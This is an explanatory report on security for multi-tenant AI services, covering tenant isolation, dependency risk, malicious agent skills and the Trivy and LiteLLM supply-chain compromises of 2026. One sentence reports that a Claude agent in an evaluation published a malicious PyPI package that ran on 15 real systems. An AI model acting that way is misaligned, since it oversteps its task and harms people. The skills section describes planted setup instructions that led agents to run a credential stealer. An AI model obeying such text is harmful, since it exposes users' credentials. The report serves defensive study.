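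Replicate, another hosting company, let customers upload models packaged as containers. The container uploaded by Wiz researchers shared a network with a program that had an open connection to the queue holding every customer's requests. By inserting their own commands into that connection, the researchers could read other customers' prompts and change their results.

SAP's AI Core, a service on which companies train and run models, limited what a customer's job could contact. The security firm Wiz escaped these limits by running a job under the identity of the program that enforced them. It then found internal services that required no login, one of which gave it full control of the cluster. SAP had assumed that services on a private network did not need logins.

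Wiz attacked only to demonstrate the problem, and all three companies fixed the weaknesses before it published. The fixes closed specific attack routes. The underlying design, in which the platform opens strangers' files on machines that hold its own credentials, is harder to change because opening those files is the service these platforms sell.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder took a similar route in a real attack in July 2026, this time using a malicious dataset. A worker, one of the machines Hugging Face uses to process uploaded datasets, ran the intruder's code in two ways. It ran a loading program that came with the dataset, and it executed text in the dataset's configuration as a template.

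The code then took control of the whole machine and collected credentials for the cloud and for Hugging Face's clusters. The intruder, an automated system of AI agents, used these to move into several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. When the company published its account on July 16, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It had found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and its published packages and container images were clean.

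Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It introduced stricter rules on what its clusters will run, and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. It also analyzed more than 17,000 logged actions with a language model on its own machines, after commercial providers blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. This let the company analyze the logs without sending the stolen credentials in them to an outside provider.

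Closing the two routes prevents the same attack from happening again. How far an attack using another malicious dataset could spread depends on whether each worker runs in its own virtual machine and how many clusters the worker's credentials give access to. The disclosure does not cover either point.

### Pooled or dedicated, premise by premise

Pooling GPUs saves hardware when customers are seldom busy at the same time. Suppose an operator has 20 customers, each of which needs one GPU 5 percent of the time. Dedicated machines would require 20 GPUs. If the customers are busy independently of each other, more than four will need a GPU at once only about 0.3 percent of the time, so a pool of four serves them almost as well with a fifth of the hardware. The saving is smaller when customers keep the same office hours, as food importers in one country do, and a customer that uses a GPU all day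 gains little by sharing it.

Pooling also depends on complete checks between customers. The flaws in WeKnora, Dify and llama.cpp show how easily a check can be missed. A query without a tenant condition does no harm in a database that holds only one tenant's records. Separate databases need no extra GPUs, so an operator can remove much of this risk while the customers still share a model.

Sharing machines between customers assumes that they can accept some leakage of information about them. Giving each tenant its own cache prevents tenants from detecting each other's cached text, but it slows responses. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent on a 70-billion-parameter model. In one collection of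 conversations tested in that paper, 25.49 percent of the cached work was reusable between users and only 7.06 percent within one user's own requests. Separate caches would therefore lose more than three-quarters of the reuse, which is consistent with the claim in *CachePrune* that they give up most of the benefit.

Separate copies also take memory. Wu and colleagues put the KV cache at roughly 1 megabyte per token. If the operator's standing instructions are 2,000 tokens long, separate copies for 20 active tenants fill about 40 gigabytes, half the memory of the GPU in that study. The operator could instead keep one copy permanently in the cache for everyone. A could learn nothing about B from its presence, because it would be there whatever B did. The inference server would have to support this. As Sun and Xiao describe it, vLLM's salt applies from the first token of the prompt, so tenants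 with different salts could not share the copy.

Pooling is also safe only if a hostile file or program from one customer cannot take over a machine that others use. Containers alone give weak protection against this because they share the host's kernel. Lightweight virtual machines such as Firecracker, which Amazon developed for running customers' code, each have their own kernel. Firecracker's developers report that each one uses less than 5 megabytes of extra memory and starts in about an eighth of a second. GPUs are harder to share this way, since a virtual machine normally gets a whole card or a fixed slice of one. Putting an inference server in a virtual machine also does not separate A's prompts from B's if the server handles them together.

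The case for dedicated machines assumes that the separate copies really are separate. At Hugging Face, an intruder used stolen credentials to move between clusters. If the operator's staff accounts, build pipeline or management tools can reach every copy, an attacker who takes over any of them can too.

| Control | Stops | Leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache per tenant | Detecting another tenant's cached text | Delays when others are busy, hostile code | First token 2.3 to 38.9% later, more GPU memory |
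| Lightweight virtual machine per tenant | Escapes through a shared kernel | Hypervisor flaws, credentials kept inside | Small for ordinary programs, high if each needs a GPU |
| Dedicated machine per tenant | Timing leaks and delays between tenants | Credentials and software common to all copies | Idle hardware, five times as much in the example |

An operator can isolate each part of the service differently. A and B could share an inference server with separate caches, while the program that opens their uploaded files runs in a new virtual machine for each file, with no credentials and no network access except to return the extracted text. This adds little cost, because extracting text from a contract seldom needs a GPU, and it isolates the step where a stranger's file is most likely to run code. An importer that considers even the timing of its requests a trade secret would still need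 a dedicated model server, and would have to pay for it while it is idle.

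## Vulnerable, malicious and compromised dependencies

The invented operator can open customers' files in a virtual machine that holds no credentials. Its own software has to run with real rights, however, and most of that software came from other people. A dependency is any component or service made by others that a system relies on, and an AI service has more kinds of them than an ordinary website:

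| Dependency | In the example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | The gateway package and everything it installs | Anyone who can publish under those names |
| Build tools | Programs that test and package the web application | Their publishers |
| Container images | The file that contains the inference server | Whoever controls the image's tag |
| Models | The embedding model and the model that writes answers | The account that hosts the files |
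| Datasets | Sample questions for testing the search | The account that hosts the files |
| Agent skills | Instructions for comparing two contracts | The owner of the code repository |
| MCP servers | A freight-price lookup run by another company | That company, at any moment |
| Hosted vendors | Extra model capacity during busy hours | The vendor and its own suppliers |

A direct dependency is one that the operator chooses by name, such as the gateway. A transitive dependency is installed because another dependency needs it. If the gateway is LiteLLM, the operator also gets the web framework Starlette, and may never have heard of it. A model can also depend on earlier models, because publishers often take someone else's model and train it further, which is called fine-tuning.

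### Three kinds of bad component

A vulnerable component contains an unintentional flaw, such as ChromaDB's late login check. The publisher is still trustworthy, so the operator should install the fixed version and, until it can, block outsiders from reaching the flaw.

A malicious component is built to do harm, and its publisher often gives it a name close to that of a popular one. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that the security company Acronis found these skills, made for the AI agent OpenClaw, posing as utilities. It also found harmful files on Hugging Face disguised as models, datasets and AI applications. Because no fixed version will be released, the operator has to remove the component, rebuild any machine that ran it and replace every credential that machine could read.

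A compromised component was legitimate until an intruder altered it, as happened to LiteLLM's October release. The operator must clean up as thoroughly as it would after installing a malicious component, but it can return to an earlier version and use later ones once the publisher has regained control. Updating promptly, as is usually advised, can do damage because the newest version is the harmful one.

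The difference also matters for software that the operator has installed but hardly uses. A mistake in a function that nobody calls does no harm, but a malicious or altered package can run its code as soon as someone installs or loads it.

One campaign can include both malicious and compromised components. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes password-stealing malware that the company AIR Security had found in 487 public code repositories by November 26, 2026. The attackers created hundreds of these repositories as copies of AI skills. Twenty others belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen. AIR Security advises everyone who ran an infected module of either kind to reinstall their computer and change their passwords and tokens from a clean one. People can use the developer's repositories again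 once he has repaired them, but they have no reason to trust the copies.

Setup instructions can also name a package that doesn't exist, and whoever registers that name first controls what people install. During an Anthropic evaluation in 2026, a Claude agent came across such instructions and published a malicious package on PyPI. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

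### Three studies of known flaws

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications published on Hugging Face by July 18, 2025. They traced the dependencies of the libraries listed in each application's requirements file and checked all of these libraries against public vulnerability databases. Nearly half of the dependency chains were seven links long, and the longest had 15. They found that 49 percent of the applications relied on at least one library with a known vulnerability, and about 70 percent of those applications could have reduced the risk by updating.

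Most of these applications are probably experiments, since 2,498 had no more than 50 likes. The 49 percent figure is therefore a weak guide to commercial services with staff who maintain them. It may also be too low, because a requirements file doesn't list what comes with the container image.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the public code of 52 open language models. They reported that 25 of the 33 repositories with dependency files (75.8 percent) included a vulnerable dependency. Some files accept a range of package versions instead of naming an exact one, and they counted a range as vulnerable if any version in it was. An installer usually picks the newest version that fits, so it may never select a vulnerable one.

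Liu and colleagues collected 890 flaws in the packages that language-model repositories use. TensorFlow (machine learning), Django (websites) and Ansible (server configuration) account for 71 percent of them. The median flaw existed for 56.2 months before it was disclosed, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Liu and colleagues suggest that packages for language models receive less scrutiny. But one TensorFlow update fixed 117 low-severity flaws, so the history of a single project strongly affects the result.

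For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models. They found 295, which covered 133 packages. About a fifth had no fix when they collected the data. They excluded packages unrelated to language models and drew 100 advisories at random. Two people then labeled each by hand using a list of risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. They put 44 under "supply chain", 20 under excessive permissions for the model and 18 under prompt injection, with some advisories in several categories.

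Most advisories like these 44 report honest mistakes rather than attacks on the supply chain, and the supply-chain label covers flaws in any third-party part of a system, including missing logins. The study also can't show how many services ran the affected versions or how many flaws remain unreported.

None of the three studies establishes whether an attacker could reach the flawed code in a running service. Pillow, a library for opening images, had the most critical flaws in Ma's collection. Suppose one of them is in the code for a rare image format. If the invented operator accepts only plain text, no customer can make the service run that code. If it accepts scanned contracts, a user at B can upload an image in that format and attack a program that also opens A's files. Two operators with the same list of libraries can therefore face different risks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that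 a project may never call the vulnerable function, and they measure possible exposure instead. Someone would have to trace or test each program to find out whether the flaw is reachable. The published shares indicate how often operators will have something to check, but they exclude flaws that nobody has disclosed yet.

### Skills that turned harmful

An agent skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent reads when it is relevant to a task. The agent then acts on them with its existing permissions.

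Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces one set of skills through July 2026. On July 2, an attacker copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub project with a similar name. By July 5, the copied skills, still identical to the originals, were being installed from skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On July 11, the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a credential-stealing program. Each skill's main file still described a legitimate task and directed agents to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting, so a reviewer who read only that file would have found nothing wrong.

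The skills were on the registry's trending list that same day, and by August 1 their counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. That total isn't a count of victims, because Vercel counts installs, not people, and the total combines several skills that refer to one another. It also includes installs from before July 11, and an agent that never opened the setup guide may never have run the program. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

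The same attacker put two Python packages on PyPI in July, and researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within one. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they became harmful, perhaps partly because package scanners look for harmful code and this attack started with a sentence in a document. A study by OX Security, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, is consistent with this explanation. Of the skills it flagged, 26 percent contained text meant to manipulate the agent, and none of them ran code on installation.

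Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that people who had already installed them must delete their own copies. In a press release, Zenity (2026) describes dozens of other dangerous skills, one of which collected more than 250,000 installs over several months. The release also announces Zenity's own service for testing skills, which runs each one in a sealed environment and monitors its behavior. This can catch harm that reading a skill would miss, but the Paperclip copies would have passed such a test on July 5.

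Automatic scanners miss some malicious skills and flag some harmless ones. Three scanners had approved a skill from the campaign that AIR Security found. *MalSkills* (2026) tested a scanner on about 150,000 public skills. The scanner flagged 620, and the researchers read each one and confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were in three registries that already had their own protections.

An MCP server that runs on someone else's machines is even harder to check, because the operator never receives a copy. OX Security found that 67 percent of the MCP servers it examined ran on the publisher's infrastructure. It could identify a source owner for only 70 percent, compared with 93 percent of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It also found that 82 percent, presumably of the servers it flagged, were malicious in the first version it saw, so the slow change that Zenity documented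 may be less common than malice from the start.

### The chance that at least one fails

Small risks add up across many dependencies. Suppose each has a probability p of being harmful. The chance that a given one is safe is 1 − p. If the dependencies are independent of each other, the chance that all n are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16 percent. At that rate, an operator that picked ten skills at random would have a 1.6 percent chance of getting at least one malicious skill, and an operator that picked 50 would have a 7.7 percent chance. The true share may be higher, since the count includes only skills whose harmful behavior the researchers confirmed.

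But harmful components come in groups. In the same study, one actor was responsible for 54.1 percent of the malicious activity, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 703 malicious skills from public sources came mostly from a few large campaigns. By the formula, the chance that five or more of 50 skills are harmful is about two in 100 million. Yet anyone who installed five skills from the false Paperclip project got five harmful ones, because one person controlled them all. If all 50 skills came from a single publisher with a 0.16 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance of installing any harmful skill would drop from 7.7 to 0.16 percent, but if the publisher were dishonest, all 50 would be harmful. The average number of harmful skills is the same in both cases. When harmful skills are grouped, the formula therefore overstates the chance of installing any and badly understates the chance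 of installing many.

Compromising one package can also raise p for others. Malware on a developer's computer can steal her publishing credentials, put harmful code in her other packages and so reach the developers who install them. SC Media reports that self-spreading malware compromised more than 170 packages in the first of two waves in May and June 2026, and 32 of Red Hat's cloud packages in the second. The malware also reached two computers belonging to OpenAI employees. An operator's risk thus depends partly on the habits of developers whose software it has never installed. Shifat and colleagues cite research on npm which found that a small number of maintainers' accounts could affect large parts of the registry.

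Many AI models also derive from a few originals. Ma and colleagues traced the ancestry of 109,211 models and found that 90.1 percent belonged to families descended from 161 original models. An operator that uses models from three publishers may therefore have three versions of the same original, all with its flaws.

The formula works better for honest mistakes, since a programmer's slip in one library doesn't make a slip in an unrelated one more likely.

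### Bills of materials

When someone announces a flaw in Starlette, an operator first needs to know whether any of its services use Starlette. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions, licenses and dependencies on each other. With an up-to-date SBOM for each service, the operator can find out in minutes, even if Starlette is only a transitive dependency.

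An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets, and can record which model a publisher started from, what data it used, and the known limitations. Much of this comes from the model card, a description that the publisher writes for human readers. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate these documents from the model cards and other files of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. All of the documents had the required fields, but those cover little more than the document's structure and the model's identity. Entries on limitations, safety risks and responsible use were sparse or missing. The tool can miss information that the publisher put somewhere unexpected, so an empty field doesn't prove that the publisher left the information out.

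Datasets are the largest gap. Only 308 of the 3,859 applications that Ma and colleagues studied named the datasets they used. If someone found that a popular dataset contained planted text, most operators could not tell whether their models were trained on it.

Even a complete list leaves the operator with work to do:

- It shows that Pillow is present, but not whether customers can reach the flawed part.
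- It gives the name and version of a package, but an intruder's altered copy may carry the same ones. Detecting that takes hashes and signatures, which the section on pinning covers.
- It can name an outside model host without revealing what the host runs.
- It doesn't record which keys a component can read, and these decide how much damage a harmful version can do.

A dependency list compiled only once soon becomes inaccurate. The build pipeline should generate a new one with every release, using the versions it installed rather than the ranges in a requirements file.

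### Writing one's own code

Some engineers would rather cut dependencies than keep better lists of them. The formula is one reason. Another is that libraries running inside one program normally share its memory and its rights, so a tiny package for formatting dates, once loaded into the invented operator's gateway, can read the same provider keys as the gateway itself. Replacing that package might take an afternoon, and its publisher, or anyone who stole the publisher's password, could no longer use it to reach A's and B's data. Many packages are candidates for replacement, since Liu and colleagues found that 60.1 percent of the packages in their sample appeared only once across the 52 repositories.

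The main objection to an operator writing its own gateway is that its programmers make mistakes too. Shifat and colleagues found no new kinds of weakness in software for language models. The most common weaknesses were old ones, such as letting a user's text run as a command, and an in-house team could easily repeat them. It could also leave out a tenant check, as the makers of WeKnora and Dify did. Outsiders would be less likely to find the error, and no public advisory would tell the team about it. Attackers would have no advisory either, which gives some protection, but a determined attacker can probe the service directly.

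Popular packages also get fixes that a small team may never make. Projects whose maintainers had fixed their flaws had a median of 63,144 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, compared with 13,079 for projects with unfixed flaws. This suggests dropping obscure packages first, although popularity attracts attackers as well as reviewers. LiteLLM's millions of weekly downloads brought prompt attention when a release turned harmful, but probably also made it worth attacking.

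When an operator copies a library's code into its own project, an attacker who breaks into the publisher cannot change that copy. But the operator then gets fixes only if someone watches for them and applies them by hand. Software bills of materials may also miss the copied code.

The advice to write a replacement in-house is strongest where the replacement is short and easy to check. Skills are the clearest case, since a page of instructions for comparing two contracts is quick to write and the operator's staff know best what it should contain. Small helper packages in programs that hold keys come next. The advice is weakest for encryption, image decoding and the inference server, which take specialists years to build and where an amateur version would probably have more flaws than the original. For these, the operator can still install fewer optional parts.

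## How a hijacked release reaches running deployments

An operator that installs a popular gateway instead of writing one trusts its publishers and the tools they use to build each release. On March 24, 2026, seven months before the October release described in the first section, attackers exploited one of LiteLLM's build tools to put two harmful versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. Accounts agree on when the first version appeared but differ by more than two hours on when PyPI blocked it, and most estimates of the damage depend on that time.

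### The scanner in the build pipeline

Trivy is an open-source program that scans software for known flaws, and many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines. Its maintainer, Aqua Security, had already lost control of it once that year. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's automation in late February and stole a token with broad rights. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, so the attackers still had access.

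Aqua publishes a ready-made job that other projects add to their pipelines to run its scanner, Trivy, and each version of the job has a tag. On March 19 at 17:43 UTC, the attackers pointed 76 of the 77 tags at harmful code, so a pipeline that had been set to use the same version for years received that code instead. They also published a harmful version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. The added code collected the pipeline's credentials while the scan still gave its normal results, so developers had no reason to look closer.

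Aqua says it contained the attack at 20:38, about three hours after it began. But Aqua's list of affected components shows pipelines could still fetch the harmful job until 05:40 the next morning, 12 hours after the first change. On March 22 the attackers got back into Aqua's systems and published two more harmful Trivy images.

The attackers, a group that calls itself TeamPCP, used the stolen credentials to attack other projects. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attacks through dozens of JavaScript packages between March 20 and 22, tools from the security company Checkmarx on March 23, LiteLLM on March 24, and Telnyx, a package for telephone services, on March 27.

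### How the publishing token leaked

Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, name three weaknesses in its build pipeline in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). The pipeline installed the Trivy scanner without pinning its version, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries that distribute LiteLLM's container images. A malicious version of Trivy could therefore read publishing credentials that a scanner doesn't need.

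PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the uploads to a token exposed through Trivy, but nobody has shown which copy of Trivy took it. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, argue that the pipeline always fetched the newest Trivy and so ran the harmful 0.69.4. But Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the installer fetched the clean version, 0.69.3, in every run in a sample of LiteLLM's pipeline logs from March 19 to 24. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) instead attributes the theft to Aqua's ready-made job, but Boost found no trace of that job in LiteLLM's public code.

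Boost checked only a sample of runs and could have missed the relevant one, so its check doesn't rule out the pipeline. Boost also says a developer may have run the harmful scanner on their own computer. LiteLLM's repairs included running each pipeline step in a separate environment, which would do little to protect credentials stored on a laptop.

Boost counted more than 230 secrets that the pipeline's scanning job could access. The true number is lower, because Boost's published list includes some ordinary settings, such as region names and retry limits. It also includes credentials for production databases, several cloud accounts and most of the model providers that LiteLLM connects to.

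### Two versions, 13 minutes apart

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, so neither had a matching release in the project's public code repository.

Both versions searched for cloud logins, keys for remote access to servers, database passwords, settings files, command history and cryptocurrency wallets. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a server with a name resembling LiteLLM's own. They also tried to install a second program that would keep running and fetch further instructions. On machines running Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster, the code tried to read every stored secret and copy itself to every machine, so an operator running its gateway in such a cluster could lose much more than the gateway's keys.

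In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded the gateway module, so it did not run for developers who used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started in the environment where the package was installed, even if no program there used LiteLLM.

The official advisory, reproduced in Schaumann (2026), *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, incorrectly states that the malicious code ran when a program imported any module from the package. Only some imports triggered the code in 1.82.7, and in 1.82.8 it could run without any import. An operator who relied on the advisory might have judged a machine safe because LiteLLM was installed but unused, although 1.82.8 had already sent out the machine's credentials.

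### What a gateway has within reach

Snyk points out that TeamPCP chose tools that need wide access. Two were security scanners, which read other people's code and settings, and the third was a gateway that stores provider keys. In the invented service, neither A nor B installed the gateway, so neither could have prevented or noticed a theft there.

LiteLLM is also installed on many machines as a dependency of other software. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* lists 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on it, of which 2,054 (88 percent) allowed the harmful versions. This tally counts an abandoned experiment the same as a popular framework, so it is a poor measure of how many people were at risk. But Snyk found that developers of several widely used AI tools, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI, moved to exclude the two versions that same day.

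### Why the official image escaped

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the harmful versions did not affect customers who ran its official Docker image. LiteLLM builds that image from a list of exact dependency versions, so the build did not download the newest LiteLLM from PyPI. Starting another container from the finished image doesn't involve PyPI.

Like that image, LiteLLM's hosted service and installations made directly from its public code were safe. But an operator who built their own image on March 24 and installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could have received harmful code and then copied it to every server that used the image.

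Official image users were lucky as well. By Dholakia and Jaff's account, the credentials for publishing images sat in the same environment as the PyPI token, so whoever took one could probably have taken the others. The October attack did reach the official image. (How much exact versions protect an operator in general is the subject of the next section.)

### A crash gives the code away

The March release was discovered because of a bug. Each time Python started, the code in 1.82.8 launched another copy of Python, which ran the code again. The copies multiplied until the machine stopped responding.

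The hijacked LiteLLM release reached the laptop of Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, without his asking for it. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces his conversation with Claude Code as he tried to find out why. At 10:58, his code editor, Cursor, started a plugin that downloaded its dependencies afresh, including LiteLLM. His project's own copy was an old version with an upper limit on updates, so it was safe.

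McMahon forced the laptop to restart at 11:09, after it had reached about 11,000 processes. Claude Code's first answer was that the suspicious commands were harmless and probably its own. Half an hour into the investigation, it found the file that caused them. At 11:58 McMahon had it download a fresh copy of version 1.82.8 from PyPI into an isolated container to confirm that the harmful file came with the official package. He emailed PyPI at once, and FutureSearch published a warning within minutes.

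The attackers tried to suppress news of the compromise. Another researcher opened a public report on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48, and at 12:49 someone closed it from the account of LiteLLM's chief executive. Boost later counted 334 comments under the report, 293 of them stock thank-you messages. Most of these came from years-old accounts belonging to real developers, whose logins the attackers had presumably stolen. Within 15 minutes of the closure, the attackers also used the chief executive's account to make 70 of the company's private code repositories public. Several appeared to contain the settings of named customers' live gateways.

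### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

PyPI can quarantine a package, which stops anyone from installing it while staff investigate. The windows in the accounts below all start at 10:39 and reportedly end at the quarantine. The last column is the length of the window multiplied by Snyk's figure of about 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day, or about 2,360 a minute.

| Account | Quarantine (UTC) | Length | Most downloads possible |
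|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 11:19 | 40 minutes | 94,000 |
| FutureSearch's download analysis | 11:25 | 46 minutes | 109,000 |
| PyPI | about 13:11 | 2 hours 32 minutes | 359,000 |
| Snyk | about 13:38 | 3 hours | 423,000 |

The two short accounts can't be right, because McMahon's fresh download at 11:58 shows that PyPI was still supplying 1.82.8 more than half an hour after the periods they give had ended. FutureSearch published both that log and the 46-minute figure. Neither LiteLLM nor FutureSearch explains how it timed the quarantine.

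PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI applied the quarantine itself. It gives intervals instead of clock times, with the first report arriving 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine following 1 hour and 12 minutes later. Since the upload was at 10:39, the first report arrived at 11:58, which matches the time of McMahon's email in his log. Snyk marks its time as approximate and may have recorded when people noticed the quarantine.

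The download counts also support the longer window. PyPI reports over 119,000 downloads of the two harmful versions, which is more than the 94,000 that all versions together would normally get in 40 minutes.

Two later times mark the permanent removal of the harmful versions. Snyk reports that PyPI deleted them and lifted the quarantine at 15:27, while Dholakia and Jaff say the deletion was complete by 16:00. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko's report suggests that nobody could install any version of LiteLLM from PyPI between about 13:11 and 15:27, because the quarantine covered the whole package.

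The choice of time window matters most to operators searching their own records. LiteLLM advises checking for installations between 10:39 and 16:00, which is long enough by any account of the timing. But the user-contributed search scripts on the same page cover 08:00 to 12:44 by default. By PyPI's timeline, they would miss the last 27 minutes before the quarantine. If downloads continued at the average rate for the whole window, about 21,000 of the harmful downloads happened in those minutes.

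### From downloads to exposed organizations

The ceiling of 94,000 assumes that every installer took a harmful version. In practice, the number of harmful downloads is roughly

rate × time × share of installers that take the newest version

PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installs a minute, based on 15 to 20 million a week. Snyk gives a higher figure, close to Trend Micro's count of 3,408,615 for a single day. At PyPI's rate, there would be about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes. The 119,000 harmful downloads are 46 percent of that, consistent with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of installations don't specify a fixed version. At the same share, a 40-minute window would have produced about 31,000 harmful downloads.

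FutureSearch counted 46,996 harmful downloads in the 46 minutes it examined, 32,464 of version 1.82.8 and 14,532 of 1.82.7, so demand in that period was higher than usual. If its count and PyPI's are comparable, at least 72,000 more followed after 11:25, the time at which FutureSearch believed PyPI had stopped them, and these made up about 60 percent of the total.

Downloads still overstate the number of victims. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 downloads of 1.82.8 through pip, Python's standard installer, as an environment in which the code ran. But a company whose automated tests reinstall everything every five minutes would account for 30 downloads in PyPI's window, all exposing the same few credentials. Security researchers, including McMahon, also downloaded copies to study. Many of those who received 1.82.7 never loaded the gateway module.

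Download counts can also understate how many machines ran the code. One download that ends up in a company's container image can run on hundreds of servers. Installers also keep copies of packages they have fetched, and in its first warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), FutureSearch tells users to delete those copies so that a later installation doesn't bring the harmful version back. McMahon set off the code a second time just by reopening his editor. Nobody has published a count of distinct machines, and the download logs alone aren't enough to produce one.

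### Files from 2,500 organizations

In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK obtained roughly 434,000 files that the attackers had captured, and it connected them to more than 2,500 organizations. The Hacker News (2026) stresses that this is not a count of victims, because CloudSEK assessed where the files came from but did not check with the organizations. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* wrongly describes the 434,000 files as 434,000 build pipelines. It also includes a more careful breakdown from the firm Hudson Rock, which found 118,829 records from build machines, tied to 2,488 business domains.

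Most of these organizations probably never encountered the compromised LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined the dates in 2,188 of the records and found that 2,085 (95 percent) contained stolen data from before March 24. The earliest was from 18:05 on March 19, 22 minutes after the attackers moved Trivy's tags. The thefts at these organizations therefore began with Trivy, although SOCRadar's headline attributes them all to the LiteLLM breach.

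That leaves 103 organizations whose first record dates from March 24 or later, but this count is a poor measure of the LiteLLM release's impact. The files come from build pipelines, whereas LiteLLM also runs on laptops and servers, and the collection may hold only part of what the attackers took. SOCRadar rates only 56 percent of its matches as high confidence. It also repeats the 40-minute window and claims that it led to hundreds of thousands of installs, which is more than twice the number expected from its own figure of 3.4 million downloads a day.

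The clearest confirmed harm also came through Trivy. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and take about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

### Hijacked releases after March

In May 2026, attackers published harmful versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites. They also compromised packages from the French model developer Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking models' output. SOCRadar lists TanStack and Mistral AI among TeamPCP's targets.

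The wave of self-spreading malware described in the previous section reached two computers belonging to OpenAI employees. This could happen without OpenAI publishing anything harmful or running a flawed service. Employees' computers are useful targets because developers often keep credentials on them for source code and cloud systems that outsiders can't reach directly.

Attackers hijacked releases at the AI company Tensorlake on October 8 and at LiteLLM again on October 21. On November 17, someone published two harmful versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, as in LiteLLM 1.82.8, and that the toolkit kept working normally.

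The code gathered stored passwords and keys, including those in the memory of up to 300 other running programs. It also requested new tokens from cloud services, which a build machine can often obtain without a stored password. The security company StepSecurity cautions that nobody has confirmed these requests succeeded. If they did, replacing the stored credentials would not cancel the new tokens.

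None of the companies that analyzed the agent-framework release could explain how the attacker gained the right to publish it. PyPI quarantined the first harmful version, 1.26.1, but this did not revoke the attacker's access, and the attacker then uploaded 1.26.2. Microsoft could not be sure it had cut off that access until it knew how the attacker had got in.

| Release | Publishing right abused | When the code ran | Time to detection | Scale | Confirmed harm |
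|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, March 19 | Access that survived Aqua's replacement of credentials | When a pipeline ran the scanner | About 3 hours, but 12 before one component was clean | 2,085 organizations in files stolen before March 24 | Data taken from a European Commission cloud account |
| LiteLLM, March 24 | PyPI token exposed through Trivy | 1.82.7 on loading the gateway, 1.82.8 at every start of Python | First report after 1 h 19 min, quarantine after 2 h 32 min | Over 119,000 downloads | Code ran on a FutureSearch laptop, no confirmed total |
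| Telnyx, March 27 | PyPI token exposed through Trivy | When a program imported the package | First report after 1 h 45 min, quarantine after 3 h 42 min | No count from PyPI | None named by PyPI |
| agent-framework, November 17 | Unexplained | At every start of Python | No times in Help Net Security's report | 192,534 downloads in a normal month | None reported by Help Net Security |

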